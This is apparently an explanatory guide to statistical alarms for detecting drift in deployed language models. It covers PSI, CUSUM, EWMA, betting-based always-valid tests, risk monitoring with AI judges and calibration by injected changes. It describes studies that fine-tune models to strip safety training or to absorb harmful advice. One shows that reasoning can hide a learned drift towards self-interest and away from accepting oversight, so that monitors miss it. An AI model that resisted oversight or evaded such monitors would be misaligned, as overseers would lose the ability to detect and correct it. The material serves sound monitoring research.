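Suppose the four smallest of 30 p-values are 0.0001, 0.002, 0.008 and 0.012, and the other 26 are all above 0.1. With q at 10%, the limits for the first four ranks are 0.0033, 0.0067, 0.01 and 0.0133, so the procedure flags all four measures. Bonferroni at 10% compares every p-value with 0.0033 and flags only two.

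This extra power helps little in deciding whether to raise an alarm. On a night when nothing has changed, every flag is false, so the share of false flags is 100% if there are any and zero if there are none. A 10% limit on the average share therefore allows a false alarm on up to 10% of unchanged nights. Since nearly all nights are unchanged, q would have to be about as small as the false-alarm rate under Bonferroni. The procedure is more useful after an alarm, when the operators already suspect a change and want to know which measures it affected.

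### When drift detectors cry wolf

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often common detectors raise false alarms when run daily. Singh used about 30,000 census records with 14 features each, such as age and occupation. Every day for 30 days, he compared a random batch of these records with the full set, so every alarm was false. He repeated this for ten batch sizes from 50 to 500, with five random seeds for each.

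The worst detector was the population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones. It sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of today's records in each bin, pᵢ, with the share of reference records, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Singh used ten bins and the customary threshold of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. It raised alarms on an average of 29 days with 100 records a day, 12.2 with 150, 1.6 with 200, and none with 300 or more.

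PSI can't be negative, so sampling noise always pushes it up. When pᵢ is close to qᵢ, each term is roughly (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ. With n records today and m in the reference set, the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² for unchanged data is qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Adding up the B bins gives

expected PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, the expected PSI without drift is 0.18 for 50 records, close to the threshold of 0.2, but only 0.06 for 150 and 0.045 for 200. The chance of exceeding the threshold can be calculated because PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. If any one of 14 independent features can set off the alarm, we would expect alarms on practically all 30 days with 50 records, on 7 days with 100, and on almost none with 150.

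The formula therefore explains the result for 50 records but not the 12.2 days for 150. Rare bins may account for some of the difference. Many census features are categories or mostly zeros, so they can't be divided into ten equal groups. The logarithm is undefined when a bin has no records today, so software typically replaces the zero with a tiny number. If a bin holds 3% of the reference records and none of today's, and the software substitutes 0.01% for the zero, that bin alone adds 0.17 to the index. Whatever the cause, a fixed threshold of 0.2 does not adjust for batch size. Under the chi-squared approximation, a false-alarm rate of 0.135% for one ten-bin feature requires a threshold of about 0.54 with 50 records, 0.18 with 150 and 0.05 with 500.

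Singh also tested three statistical detectors with and without a Bonferroni correction. One was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of single features, and the other two compare all the features together. He writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity somewhat. The tables in his appendix don't support this. For all three detectors and all ten batch sizes, the false-alarm counts and their standard deviations are identical with and without the correction. The appendix gives detection rates only for the uncorrected versions, so it doesn't show whether the correction reduced sensitivity.

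The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise an alarm on about 1.5 of 30 unchanged days, but the three detectors averaged between 0.2 and 0.3. Singh gives his corrected rate as about 0.7%, which would produce 0.2 alarm days, so both sets of runs apparently used the corrected threshold. (The correct figure for 14 features is 0.05/14, or 0.36%.) This doesn't affect the PSI results, but it means the study can't show the benefits or drawbacks of the Bonferroni correction in practice.

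### Adding up small rises with CUSUM

A threshold that looks at one night at a time ignores what happened on earlier nights. Ten successive scores of 13% in the nightly example would be very strong evidence of a change, yet none of them comes near 17.5%. CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence. With z as the night's score in sigmas above the baseline mean, the running total is

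Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the total drift downwards while the model is unchanged, and the floor at zero prevents good nights from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. With a sigma of 2.5 points, the operators subtract 11.25% (the mean of 10% plus an allowance of 1.25 points) from each night's score, add the result to the total, and raise the alarm above 12.5 points. Here is a possible run after the true failure rate has risen by one sigma, to 12.5%:

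| Night | Score | Score minus 11.25% | Running total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 14.5% | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 11.0% | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 15.0% | 3.75 | 9.75 |
| 6 | 10.0% | −1.25 | 8.50 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 9.75 |
| 8 | 9.5% | −1.75 | 8.00 |
| 9 | 14.5% | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 13.0% | 1.75 | 13.00 (alarm) |

No single score exceeds 15%. The total also gives a rough date and size for the change. It was last at zero before night 1, which suggests the change began around then. It grew by an average of 1.3 points a night, and adding that to 11.25% suggests a new failure rate of about 12.5%.

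The allowance should be half the rise the operators most want to catch. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, traces this rule to the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For a normal score z and a rise of δ sigmas, that logarithm is δ(z − δ/2), so adding up z − δ/2 gives the same total up to a constant factor. With this allowance, CUSUM detects a rise of δ faster on average than any other chart with the same average run length for an unchanged process.

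According to tables by the statistical software company SAS, a one-sided CUSUM with these settings takes 10.4 checks on average to detect a one-sigma rise, which matches the delay of about 10 nights in the run above. It gives a false alarm once in 931 checks. The one-sided three-sigma rule takes 44 checks to detect the same rise and gives a false alarm once in 741, so CUSUM is faster and gives fewer false alarms. CUSUM detects the 3-point rise in about 8 nights, compared with 28 for the three-sigma rule.

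CUSUM is slower for large jumps, because one night's evidence seldom fills the total. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives average run lengths for charts that watch for both rises and falls, which halves the time between false alarms for CUSUM and the three-sigma rule:

| Shift in the mean | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
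|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 sigmas | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 sigmas | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that engineers often run CUSUM and the three-sigma rule together for this reason. It also describes a head start, which sets the CUSUM total to h/2 instead of zero just after a repair, when the fault may still be there. This cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 checks to 6.4, while the average run length for an unchanged process falls only from 465 checks to 430.

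An older way to detect small shifts, used in factories, is to add rules about patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the mean. Each rule is another test, so adding rules makes false alarms more frequent. A well-known set of four, including the three-sigma rule, reduces the average run length for an unchanged process to about 92 points, from 370 with the three-sigma rule alone.

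CUSUM can't distinguish a small lasting rise from a baseline mean that was slightly too low, which matters when the baseline is short. If the mean of 28 nights is too low by one standard error, or about 0.19 sigma, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 210 nights instead of once in 931. The same error affects the three-sigma rule less, shortening its interval between false alarms from 741 nights to about 400. Similar scores on neighbouring nights can also cause false alarms in CUSUM, because several busy nights in a row look like a small change.

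Raising h to 6 is a precaution against false alarms that delays detection of a one-sigma rise by only two nights on average. SAS gives an average run length of 2,553 checks for an unchanged process and 12.4 for a one-sigma rise. If the operators' baseline mean is too low by one standard error, they still get only about one false alarm in 420 nights. For the nightly example, the best simple arrangement seems to be a CUSUM with h = 6 (15 points) alongside the single-night threshold, since the threshold catches sudden large faults.

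### The exponentially weighted moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent nights more weight than old ones. If S is the night's score,

Zₜ = λSₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

where Z starts at the baseline mean and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.2, tonight's score has a weight of 20%, last night's 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The upper limit on night t is

x̄ + Lσ √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] )

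The square root is the standard deviation of Z, measured in sigmas. It starts at λ and, for λ = 0.2, levels off at one third after a few weeks. With L = 2.938, as in the table above, the limit in the nightly example settles at about 12.4%.

EWMA and CUSUM differ little in the table, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. EWMA estimates the current failure rate, which is easier to explain to colleagues than CUSUM's running total. A larger λ makes EWMA behave more like the three-sigma rule, and a smaller λ makes it behave more like CUSUM. But EWMA has no floor, so a run of unusually good nights just before a change can delay the alarm.

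### Looking as often as one likes

CUSUM and EWMA keep false alarms rare, but even an unchanged model will eventually trigger one. A regulator who would suspend a model after an alarm may want a stronger guarantee, such as no more than a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction can provide this only if the regulator fixes the number of checks in advance.

Ordinary tests no longer guarantee their stated false-alarm rate when someone keeps checking and stops at the first significant result. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated ten times as data accumulate in equal batches, gives at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, from the documentation of the AI-monitoring library GLIDE, demonstrates the problem with a simulated assistant that gives hallucinated answers at a constant rate of 28%. The alarm is supposed to sound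 only when the rate exceeds 30%, but calculating a fresh confidence interval every week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

Always-valid tests control the chance of a false alarm over all the checks together. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built one for language models from the idea of betting:

1. The tester sends a prompt to the original model and the current one and scores both replies for some behaviour, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.
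2. A betting function φ, which is a small neural network trained only on earlier replies, converts the two scores b and b′ into a multiplier, 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).
3. The tester multiplies a running number, the wealth, by this multiplier. The wealth starts at 1.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the tester declares a change. For α = 5%, the limit is 20.
5. Otherwise the tester trains the network on the new scores as well and moves on to the next prompt.

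If the two models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however many prompts the tester uses. If the models differ, the network can learn to bet on the difference, and the wealth tends to grow.

In the nightly example, a simple bet sets φ to −0.2 for an unacceptable answer and 0 for an acceptable one. The wealth grows by 20% when only the new answer is unacceptable, shrinks by 20% when only the old one is, and otherwise stays the same. With an unchanged model, each kind of mismatch happens 9% of the time and the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the failure rate rises to 15%, the mismatches happen 13.5% and 8.5% of the time, respectively, and the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0056 per question on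 average. The wealth then reaches 20 after roughly 530 questions, or just under three nights.

That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the change happens just as the test begins. With a fixed bet, the test's wealth shrinks while the model is unchanged. After 28 quiet nights it would typically be about a billionth of its starting value, and the same rise would then take about three weeks to detect. A network that learns would bet less while it finds no difference, but after a change it would have to unlearn the quiet period. CUSUM avoids the problem because its floor at zero in effect restarts the test whenever the evidence runs out, but this also means that it can't limit the chance of a false alarm for all time. Operators can restart an always-valid test every month, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

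The guarantee also depends on fresh, comparable replies from both models. People who monitor an API usually can't query the old model any more, so they would have to use stored replies. If they used each stored reply only once, the 28 baseline nights would last for 28 nights of testing. The test would also flag a difference in the nights' conditions as a change in the model, as would a permutation test on replies from different nights.

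Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. On unchanged models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts.

They also repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models and in none for the third. Their own test gave false alarms in 4.2%, 0% and 0% of runs. There were only 24 runs per model, so 8.3% is two runs and 4.2% is one. The mathematics is a much stronger reason to avoid repeated tests than this comparison is.

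### Allowing a tolerated amount of change

A test that eventually detects any difference will also detect differences that nobody cares about. Richter and colleagues let the tester choose a tolerance ε and divide every multiplier by e^ε, so the wealth grows only when a multiplier exceeds e^ε. They suggest setting ε to the size of a change that the operators already accept. In one experiment, they set it to 0.0038, their estimate of the difference between Llama 3 and the same model with other sampling settings. The test still identified all five versions that had received further training on unrelated tasks. Its detection rate fell to zero as ε rose to 0.076.

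In one translation experiment, the tolerance was the difference between plain prompts and prompts with worked examples. With that tolerance, the test almost always distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model after 100 prompts. For larger versions of the two models, adding worked examples made about as much difference as switching to the multilingual model, so the tolerance was high (0.06) and the test found no change in up to 600 prompts.

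Operators can easily set the tolerance, ε, far too high. The paper defines ε as a distance between the two models' scores, and for pass-or-fail marks a 5-point rise can be a distance of nearly 0.05. The nightly example contradicts a claim in an appendix that some bet can make the wealth grow whenever the distance exceeds ε. Even the best bet against a rise from 10% to 15% makes the logarithm of the wealth grow by only 0.0057 per question when the two answers are independent, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the alarm would never sound. The limit on false alarms still holds. But operators should take ε from a trial with a change they accept, as Richter and colleagues did, and shouldn't read it as a number of percentage points.

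The network can take the scores for several behaviours together if one tolerance covers them all. Behaviours with separate tolerances need separate tests, and Richter and colleagues suggest applying a Bonferroni correction to those tests.

### Monitoring the risk with few human labels

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes an alarm that responds only to a rise in the average loss, such as the share of wrong answers, and ignores changes in the data that leave performance intact. The alarm requires the true label for each answer it uses, which for a language model often means paying people to read replies.

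*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed by using an AI judge to mark most of the replies and a small human-marked sample to correct the judge's error. Suppose the judge marks 14% of 1,000 new replies as bad. On another 100 replies, people find 10 bad ones and the judge finds 13. The judge's rate is 3 points too high, so the estimate is 14 − 3 = 11%. This estimate is correct on average however poor the judge is, although a poor judge makes it noisier. The method also puts a weight on the judge's marks, which can be lowered when they don't help.

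The alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where U₀ is an upper confidence limit for the original failure rate, Lₜ is a lower limit for the average failure rate since monitoring began, and ε is the tolerated rise. Lₜ is valid at all times simultaneously. If U₀ is wrong with a probability of at most 2.5% and Lₜ ever goes wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The limits are wide because they assume so little. With the 5,600 human-marked baseline answers of the nightly example, a standard bound puts U₀ 1.8 points above the measured rate, even if all the answers are independent.

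GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* tested this method on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches, with a 20% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. When a new confidence interval was computed for each batch, the false alarm rate exceeded that limit before the streams ended. With the always-valid monitors, the rate stayed near zero, partly because their bounds are conservative and partly because the true failure rate was 5 points below the alarm level. Detection was faster and more reliable with the judge's marks added than with human labels alone, but the simulated judge agreed closely with people.

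The method reacts slowly because it tests the average since the start of monitoring. In GLIDE's other demonstration, hallucinations began to increase after week 15, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38. By then the weekly rate had risen from 28% to about 55%, while the average over all 38 weeks was only about 36%. The longer a model runs before it drifts, the longer the delay. If the nightly model ran unchanged for 300 nights and its failure rate then rose by 5 points, the true average would take another 200 nights to rise by 2 points, so a monitor of this kind with a 2-point tolerance could not correctly raise an alarm sooner. The method suits a regulator who wants to know whether a model has been worse than promised over a whole period, but operators who want to catch a fault this week need CUSUM or frequent restarts.

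### Limits that fail on another model

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested what happens when detector settings are tuned once and copied to every model. He gave three language models 100-turn conversations in which they had to keep track of something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and, at every turn, answer a question that had an exact answer. In some conversations the questions became harder at scheduled points, and a detector had to flag the resulting fall in accuracy within 33 turns.

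When the models had to rely on the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within about twenty turns, even when the questions did not get harder. The conversations meant to supply the null distribution therefore already contained a large drop in accuracy, and for most settings no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms down to 5%. Şenol removed this problem by giving the models a correct summary of the current state at every turn. He then developed a CUSUM rule for accuracy on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B.

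The rule itself was partly to blame, because it averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages. It therefore could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the unsmoothed results, with the first 30 turns of each conversation as the baseline. With its limit again set on GPT-4o-mini, it detected 13 of 18 changes on that model and raised no false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations. On Llama 3 70B, it detected 14 of 18 but raised 3 false alarms in 12. The difference in false alarms could be chance, since zero in 12 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

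A single conversation also contains too little information. Şenol calculated that, starting from 80% accuracy, an average of 20 right-or-wrong answers has an 80% chance of revealing a drop only if the drop is at least 24 points, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The Bonferroni correction divides that 5% among the 67 turns from 34 to 100, which raises the smallest detectable drop to 38 points, more than the 10 to 30 points by which the scheduled changes lowered accuracy. Averaging 18 conversations at the same turn lowers it to 9 points, even with the correction.

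Extra measures did not help detect the collapse in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. As accuracy fell, the model's repeated answers to the same question became more alike, and a score for contradictions in its reasoning barely changed. Adding such measures to a monitor raises every threshold under a Bonferroni correction and does little to improve the chance of detection.

*KAISEN* (2026) reports a similar problem with a monitor for medical risk models. Its CUSUM tracked the gap in a fairness measure between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and those with commercial insurance. Across 48 runs with an injected change, limits of 4, 6 and 8 sigmas each missed some changes. The changes in seven runs went undetected at every limit, and all seven runs shared one random seed, which suggests that something about those runs mattered more than the limit. *KAISEN* calls this largely a transfer problem.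 It also warns that the average delay makes strict limits look better than they are, because it includes only the runs in which the alarm sounded.

The published CUSUM settings are in units of sigma, so operators can reuse k = 0.5 and h = 5 or 6 on another model, but only after measuring that model's mean and sigma. The run lengths in the tables apply only if the model's scores are roughly normal and independent from one check to the next.

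## Testing the alarm with injected changes of known size

A month without an alarm can mean either that the model has not changed or that the detector never sounds. In the nightly example, calculating sigma from single marks puts the threshold at 100%, which produces no false alarms. To tell such a detector from a good one, operators have to change something on purpose and see whether the alarm sounds.

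Controlling the false-alarm rate carefully does not show that a detector will catch changes. In one study, Şenol set thresholds on 2,000 shuffled records that contained no change and checked them on another 2,000. When he replayed records that did contain a switch, his best configuration raised an alarm after the switch only 6.7% of the time, barely more than the 5% he had allowed for false alarms. His later monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, so in simulated streams with a shift injected at turn 31, it had caught none of the shifts by turn 33. By the same turn, the monitor he replaced it with had caught 45% of shifts of 0.3 and nearly all shifts of 0.5.

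Kaplan makes the same argument in an earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). Null tests show that a meter reads zero when nothing has changed, he writes, but it should also register a known loss. He therefore included two inference shortcuts that had lowered a model's ratings by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work. The instrument detected both and ranked them correctly, but his predictions were too low by about a factor of two, because the new run chose tokens at random and included a new kind of problem. Even when testers know what they injected, they still have to measure how far it moves the score under the monitor's own conditions.

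### The procedure

1. Freeze the threshold, along with the questions, the judge, the treatment of failed requests and the exact count that triggers the alarm.
2. Choose changes that could really happen and that would matter to users.
3. Make each change at several strengths, including zero.
4. Repeat the check many times at each strength.
5. Plot the detection rate against the strength.
6. Find the smallest change that the alarm catches 80% of the time, and record it next to the threshold.

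People who monitor an API can't edit the provider's model, but they can edit what surrounds it. The operators in the nightly example could add a line to the system prompt that demands shorter answers, lower the limit on reply length, or send some of the questions to a weaker model, as a routing fault might. The last change is the easiest to make at different strengths. Suppose the weaker model gives unacceptable answers to half of the questions, and a small program picks at random which questions go to it each night. With the threshold frozen at 17.5% and sigma at 2.5 points, the operators should see roughly these rates:

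| Share of questions sent to the weaker model | Mean score | Detection rate per night |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 15% | 16% | 27% |
| 20% | 18% | 58% |
| 25% | 20% | 84% |
| 30% | 22% | 96% |

The minimum detectable change, a rise of 9.6 points, corresponds to a fault that affects about 24% of requests. If the measured rates are well below those in the table, part of the detector does not work as the operators thought.

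The sizes of the injected changes need to cover the range over which the detection rate climbs. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), which concerns tools for studying the inside of a model, recommends testing a series of severities, with some near the point where half the trials succeed. If the alarm never sounds at one size and always sounds at the next, the operators know only that the detection limit lies somewhere between the two.

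Zero strength means sending the chosen questions through the same small program but back to the original model. If the alarm sounds then, the program itself has altered something, such as the temperature. A good test also injects harmless changes that the alarm should ignore. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) does this for software that converts conversations from one provider's format to another's and may lose information. Of 125 planted faults, one AI judge caught 108 and another caught 120, but the second also flagged 12 of 100 harmless changes, compared with 6 for the first.

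Repeating the test takes the most time. If the alarm sounds on 16 of 20 nights, the measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. To save effort, the operators can have the weaker model answer all 200 questions alongside the ordinary check for 28 nights. A computer can then mix the two sets of stored marks in any proportion, thousands of times, without further requests to either model. These nights should come after the baseline period, because testing a threshold on the same nights used to set it makes the result look better than it should. The mixtures all come from 28 nights, so making more of them adds no information about how results vary from night to night.

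### Where 2.8 standard errors comes from

Many evaluations state their minimum detectable change as 2.8 standard errors. The figure belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which compares two measurements and declares a change when they differ by more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the true difference is δ and its standard error is SE, the detection rate is very nearly

Φ(δ/SE − 1.96)

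A difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors is therefore detected only half the time, since chance is as likely to lower the measured value as to raise it. To be detected 80% of the time, δ must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Testers who want to miss fewer changes can use Kaplan's conversions, which multiply this total by 1.16 for a 90% detection rate and by 1.29 for 95%.

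The same logic applies to the nightly alarm, but its threshold lies 3 sigmas above the mean instead of 1.96, so the minimum detectable change is 3.84 sigmas, or 9.6 points. Comparing the two weeks before a known update with the two weeks after it can detect a much smaller change of 2.6 points, because the difference between two 14-night averages has a standard error of about 0.94 points. However, this comparison requires waiting two weeks after the update.

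The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's 30 questions could detect changes of 6.5 points in one comparison and 10.8 in another. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 50 questions in the first comparison (30 × (6.5/5)²) and 140 in the second (30 × (10.8/5)²). Paraphrases don't count towards these totals. In the nightly example, even 800 independent questions would not halve the minimum detectable change of 9.6 points, because they would not reduce the variation between nights.

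Asking each question more times helps detect smaller changes when most of the noise comes from the model's random choices. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Evan Miller in which more responses per question cut the minimum detectable change from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Comparing the two versions' answers question by question can help too. If both versions get a question right, or both get it wrong, that question carries no information about which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, therefore works from d, the share of the n questions on which the two versions disagree:

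minimum detectable change ≈ (1.960 + 0.842) × √(d/n)

If all 200 nightly questions were equally hard, two runs of the unchanged model would disagree on 18% of them, and the formula would give 8.4 points. If instead ten questions always failed and the other 190 rarely did, the runs would disagree on about 9.5%, and the formula would give 6.1 points. Neither figure includes the variation between nights.

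It is easy to overstate how small a change a test can detect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with standard errors of 3.0 to 3.5 points, which give a minimum detectable change of about 8 to 10 points. The paper corrects an earlier draft's claim of 4 to 5 points, which did not follow from the formula for minimum detectable change. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 1,500 effective pairs of trials instead of the planned 400 to 550.

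Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

The alarm may still catch a change smaller than the minimum, but it will miss it more than one time in five. So a report that "no change was detected" is useful only if it also states the minimum. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* puts this more bluntly: "A null without an MDE has no teeth", where MDE stands for minimum detectable effect.

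### Known doses of bad medical advice

Kaplan's 2026 study of disposition drift is the most complete published example of this kind of calibration for a language model's behaviour. It tests whether fine-tuning changes three of a model's general tendencies. Besides the self-interest questions, Kaplan wrote 30 questions in the same format on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. He also took 35 harmful requests, which the model should refuse, from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

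He first ran a null test, in which each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, and compared the two samples. On self-interest, the samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The count was 1 of 40 for accepting oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. This is a good result, but 40 comparisons are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A count of 2 in 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%.

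Kaplan created changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions. All the answers were correct in the 0% version, and in the others he replaced between 1% and 100% of them with subtly harmful answers to the same questions. Every version got the same amount of training, so they differed only in the share of harmful answers. He did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, using four percentages of harmful answers.

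The reference was the 0% version, which was fine-tuned on correct advice alone. This fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning off, compared with the unmodified models. If the unmodified models had been the reference, these drops would have been mistaken for effects of the bad advice, so the 0% version was worth the extra work.

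The minimum detectable change varied widely from one comparison to another. These are some of the values, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% against 0% harmful | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% against 0% harmful | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: 0% harmful against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

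Across all his listed comparisons, the range was about 3 to 11 points on self-interest and 11 to 23 on harmful requests. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to nearly every self-interest question, and small changes are easy to see when answers hardly vary. Changes were hardest to detect on the harmful requests because there were only 35 of them, without paraphrases. A safety team that relied on those requests alone could miss a 10-point fall in refusals more often than not.

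The change would not have shown up in a single overall score. In a preliminary run that covered seven tendencies, the 100% version's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the bad advice until it made up nearly all of the training data. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off and asked the same fine-tuned models again, the change appeared at much lower doses. The table gives the change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, in points:

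| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At a dose of 75%, the answers moved by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. On new medical questions, 2% of the model's answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Kaplan also measured the model's internal state along a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75%, it had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful version. That supports his view that the model had learned the change and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. The internal measure is hard to use as an alarm, though, because training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content then did.

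A little reasoning hid most of the change. At the 75% dose, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drop in aligned answers from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots cut it from 23 points to 15, although that effect was less certain. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly, but Kaplan has not tested this. Reasoning also pushes every version towards 100%, which leaves less room for differences, but this ceiling effect can't account for 30 points.

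Anyone who had injected only the 100% dose, with reasoning on, would have seen a 12-point drop and concluded that the detector works. Tests at lower doses and in the second setting showed which changes it misses. Operators whose application sometimes shortens or skips the reasoning to save money should test the detector with injected changes in each of those settings.

Neither of the two small readings in the table differs significantly from zero, but only the one for the 75% dose with reasoning on is evidence that little changed. Its 90% interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a drop of more than about 3 points is unlikely in that setting. The interval for the 25% dose with reasoning off runs from −9.2 to +0.3, which doesn't rule out a much larger drop. Kaplan reports such results as equivalence bounds, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. The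 bounds are ±2.9 points for the first reading and ±9.2 for the second.

Kaplan lists many limits to his study. He tested only two small open models, two topics of advice (the other was finance), and conversations in chat format. He made all the changes by fine-tuning and did not test provider updates or a model that deliberately hides a change. For most doses, he did only one training run. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned models ran on different servers from their reference, which adds some noise. His questions also look like test questions, though answers to the ones that looked most like tests drifted no more than the rest.

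Kaplan also calculated the minimum detectable changes from standard errors after the experiments, instead of counting how often repeated tests caught a change of each size, as the procedure above does. The null test suggests that his standard errors are about right, so the calculated values are probably close. But they describe the noise in measuring a given pair of models, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often a new fine-tune on 75% bad advice would turn out like his.

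### TinyChange and the area under the curve

Kaplan's doses test a detector of harmful tendencies. For detectors that should notice any change at all, Chauvin and colleagues released the recipe for their 58 variants per model as a public benchmark, TinyChange. It has five kinds of change, and within each kind the strength goes up by powers of two:

- ordinary fine-tuning, for between 1 and 512 steps of one example each
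- LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, for the same numbers of steps
- pruning, which sets weights to zero, with the smallest weights going first
- pruning of weights picked at random, in both cases from about 0.1% of the weights to all of them
- random noise added to every weight

The fine-tuning examples are real conversations with GPT-4. The researchers chose them because they resemble what such models already produce, so the changes are hard to notice.

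The "strength" of an injected change needs a careful definition, because two changes with the same number of training steps can differ in size by a factor of thousands. In the benchmark, LoRA was the hardest kind of change for every detector because it moved the weights less. After 256 LoRA steps, a small Qwen model's weights had moved about as far as after a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

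The researchers' measure of overlap, the probability that a score from a changed model exceeds one from an unchanged model, is known as the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. That curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, from "never sounds" to "always sounds". With their uncertainty, the overall results were:

| Detector | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
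| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 |
| Model equality testing, which compares whole responses | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 |

The averages understate how much the detectors differ on small changes. Model equality testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when pruning removed half the weights. The test using algebra questions reached that AUC with about 6% of the weights removed, and the test using log probabilities with 0.1% or less.

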